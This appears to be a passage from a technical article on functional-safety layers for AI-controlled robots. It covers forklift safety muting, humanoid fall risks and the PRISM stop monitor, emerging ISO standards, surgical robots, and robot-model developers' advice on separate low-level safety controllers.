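Faults can also take time to detect. Every two seconds, the decision maker exchanges a signal with the software that supplies its events. If the integrator sets it to react after three missed signals, detecting a broken link this way takes about six seconds, in which a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers nearly 10 metres. A separate timeout on the age of the data may act sooner.

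The early-access version has a further gap, because its decision maker ignores incoming events when a new monitor of the perception software reports a fault. NVIDIA acknowledges that this suppresses decisions instead of commanding a safe state. If the forklift is already muted, a report that somebody has walked in could therefore have no effect. NVIDIA labels the monitor a preview and says its behaviour isn't validated for safety use.

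With muting, the safety layer can still be separated from the policy that drives the forklift, so a company can retrain that policy without changing the cameras or the decision maker. But the layer now depends on another learned component, the perception network, and retraining that network means collecting the evidence for safe muting again. When a learned detector can cancel the scanner's stops, people's safety depends on the detector's accuracy. A detector that can only add stops leaves the scanner's protection intact, however badly it performs.

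Amit Goel, a senior director at NVIDIA, said in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to talk to each other often. One practical reason is that a warehouse may go back to human drivers, who also miss people, if its automatic forklift keeps stopping. NVIDIA claims that its system gives more reliable coverage than onboard sensors alone, but the launch post doesn't report how often the system misses people. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes the trailer example as a safety concept that TÜV Rheinland has inspected, which is well short of certifying a finished product.

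### Halos in a humanoid

Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot made by the American company Agility, will use Halos with sensors on the robot itself. Tech Briefs reported that Agility is building IGX Thor and the Halos operating software into its own system for detecting people. Agility's customers include Amazon, GXO and Schaeffler.

NVIDIA's inspection laboratory will assess Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity before an outside company certifies the robot. NVIDIA also sells the computer the robot is built on, and says it convenes the groups responsible for IEC 61508 and the upcoming ISO/IEC TS 22440. The laboratory has outside accreditation and doesn't issue the final certificate, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

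For now, Agility's Digit robots rely on a much simpler layer in at least one auto-parts factory, where they work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to the Wall Street Journal report.

### Why cutting power is not a safe stop

Unlike an industrial arm, a walking humanoid falls over if it loses power, and a heavy one could badly injure somebody. Neura Robotics' 4NE1 humanoid weighs 80 kilograms and releases about 630 joules if its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres in a fall. The 5-kilogram robot in the earlier force-limit example has about 1.8 joules of kinetic energy at the highest speed allowed for contact with a person's chest. Only part of the falling robot's energy would go into a person it hit, but even a small part would far exceed what the force limits were meant to allow.

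A walking humanoid also can't freeze in mid-stride. In a standard simplified model, a robot moving at speed v comes to rest if it puts its foot a distance

v√(l/g)

ahead of its centre of mass, where l is the height of that centre and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Roboticists call this spot the capture point. At 1 metre a second, with l at 0.9 metres, it is 30 centimetres ahead. If a box or somebody's foot is already there, the robot can't stop in one step.

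Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes the usual alternative to cutting power. The robot moves to a neutral position, which in this study meant standing with its arms at its sides. Operators can then attach a support harness and switch the robot off. But this move can be dangerous if the robot is holding something, standing on a slippery floor or surrounded by people.

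The institute and Siemens therefore developed PRISM, a monitor that estimates whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state. In Simplex terms, PRISM estimates the recoverable region, and the baseline controller is the move to the neutral position. The researchers used simulation to explore rare but critical states without damaging a robot. Siemens then demonstrated the monitor on a commercial robot a little over four feet tall.

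PRISM currently warns a human operator and does not override the policy. Its estimate depends on the accuracy of a simulator, which may model a wet floor or a heavy box incorrectly. Siemens has a commercial interest in this work because it sells industrial safety controllers. Ding and colleagues explained that Siemens's own engineers declined to claim certification for the stop inside the Unitree G1.

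Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal about other solutions. Neura's founder, David Reger, said that if a knee joint fails, the 4NE1 tries to recover its balance, and if it can't, it collapses onto itself. That should keep it from toppling onto somebody a metre away, but it doesn't help a person working right beside it. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts long arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics. The company says the robot will not fall because its weight is so low. Such a robot can use an ordinary stop, so its designers can borrow much more from existing machines.

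### A standard for robots that can fall

The existing standards don't fully cover walking robots in industry. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply in industrial environments.

ISO approved work on ISO 25785-1 in May 2025 to fill this gap. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, an American automation trade association, said in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. ZDNet Korea reported that the schedule allows 36 months, which puts publication around May 2028. The group had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is, so the standard will instead cover any industrial robot that needs active control to stay upright, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels.

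By mid-2026 ISO had a committee draft of Part 1 under review. It applies to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves out household and medical robots. It covers only the robot itself. A later Part 2 will cover the finished application, including the task and surroundings, so companies that install humanoids may have to wait longer for complete guidance.

Until then, a manufacturer can apply the general functional-safety standards and make its own case that the robot is safe. The easiest way to do this is to put the robot in a cage, since people outside the cage are safe even if the robot falls.

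### Homes and public places

ISO 13482 is the main safety standard for robots that work among the public. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. By mid-2026 ISO had a final draft of a revision that will cover service robots in both personal and commercial use. The draft addresses the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, adds information on functional safety, and excludes industrial and medical robots.

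*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports a test of Pepper, a wheeled humanoid, for use in a public library. The robot detected test objects in most cases, but its camera was not safety-rated, so collision avoidance had no certified role, though the bumper did. A bumper acts only after contact, so the robot has to be slow or light. If the bumper can compress by 2 centimetres and the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the robot has to be moving at less than about 0.28 metres per second to stop before the bumper is fully compressed.

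In another scenario, a park-cleaning robot failed to detect the leg of a charcoal grill. Homes have many objects that thin. They also have children, whereas ISO 10218 assumes that the people near a robot are working adults.

Many household hazards have no geometric description. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on an earlier set of robot models, includes among its safety examples a real report of a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. A robot could hand a child the pill without violating any limit on distance, speed or force. A separate layer that enforces those limits can prevent the robot from hitting the child, but something else has to recognise that the pill is dangerous.

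Makers say little publicly about how they would certify a robot for the home. Several companies plan to sell humanoids to households eventually, but none of those the Wall Street Journal quoted described a safety-rated function for such a robot. Research has a similar gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with much less attention to standards.

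Brad Porter, who runs the robot maker Cobot, thinks people should keep the risk in perspective. His company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't have a crushing grip. This is a good argument for robots that stay slow, light and weak, which may need only simple rated limits, but it doesn't apply to an 80-kilogram humanoid on a staircase.

### Hospitals and surgery

A robot that pushes carts down a hospital corridor, as some of Cobot's are meant to do, is more like a warehouse robot than a medical device. It can usually stop safely, but not if it would block a bed being wheeled to the operating theatre.

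Surgical robots come under medical-device law, and IEC 80601-2-77, published in 2019, sets particular safety requirements for them. Because these robots have to touch the patient, a safety layer can't forbid contact, but it can limit where a tool may go. Mako, an orthopaedic arm made by Stryker, resists when the surgeon pushes the saw beyond a boundary planned from a scan of the patient. The boundary defines a safe set much like those in the research papers, although the nominal action comes from the surgeon's hand.

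A safe fallback is difficult to choose in surgery. If a robot freezes with a needle in the patient's liver, the next breath moves the liver against the needle. Letting the arm move freely may be safer at that moment, while withdrawing the needle may be right a minute later. A safety layer beneath a learned surgical policy would have to identify the stage of the operation, which is much harder to verify than a distance.

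### What the developers of robot models recommend

Google DeepMind has consistently advised robot makers to put other safety systems beneath its models. In March 2025 it said that its first Gemini Robotics-ER model could work with low-level safety-critical controllers specific to each robot, and in June it described using such controllers to carry out its models' actions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (July 2026) makes a more detailed recommendation for low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, along with functional-safety mechanisms specific to the hardware.

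Google DeepMind's reasoning is sensible, because a model that runs on many robots can't come with a single braking distance, and only the robot maker can measure the right distance for each robot. The advice also suits the company commercially, because it leaves much of the certification work to customers. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says customers are responsible for using the models and equipment safely.

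Some safety behaviour belongs to the model itself. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes an approach that includes triggering low-level safety systems "when needed". Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that the newer reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can bring a robot to a safe stop if somebody comes too close. A stop that only a learned model can trigger is not a separate layer, because the robot won't stop if the model fails to notice the person. Google DeepMind describes the similar feature in the earlier models as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

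Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) also prohibits customers from using the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transport. Physical Intelligence, whose π0.5 was the policy in most of the filter experiments described earlier, doesn't appear to have published comparable advice on low-level safety controllers.

### Forecasts

Franklin expects market pressure to make companies follow the humanoid standard, even though it will not be law. She said they will have no choice if customers or regulators ask for certification. She advises humanoid makers to plan their safety architecture and certification together from the start. Her association represents the automation industry and helps write its standards, but her prediction fits the experience with factory arms, where buyers routinely ask for ISO 10218.

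Gerry Vannuffelen, the chief executive of Mantis, predicts that safety, not intelligence, will limit how widely companies can use AI robots. Peggy Johnson of Agility says that humanoids will deliver value at scale only if companies build safety into them and validate the whole system. Both run companies that would benefit if customers agreed. Still, the example of Agility's robot Digit supports their view, since it does useful work today but is kept in a cage because it can't yet work beside people where it is deployed.

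Brandt makes a more sceptical forecast in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*. He is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells arms that compete with humanoids for factory work. He expects specialised machines to remain easier to validate, and warns that some settings may require humanoids to meet PL e, the strictest performance level. His main argument is that a system's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If each joint has a 99.9% chance of lasting a year, a seven-jointed arm has a 99.3% chance of doing so without a failure. The chance falls to 82% with 200 joints, the number he gives for a typical humanoid. Two hundred seems high, and a stuck finger is seldom dangerous, but a failed knee can be.

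None of these people predicts when a robot that could injure somebody might run without a separate layer. The researchers at Carnegie Mellon expect the layer and the policy to work more closely together. Yifan Sun, who led the PRISM project, suggests that a humanoid could use the monitor to avoid states from which it can't stop safely, or at least spend less time in them.
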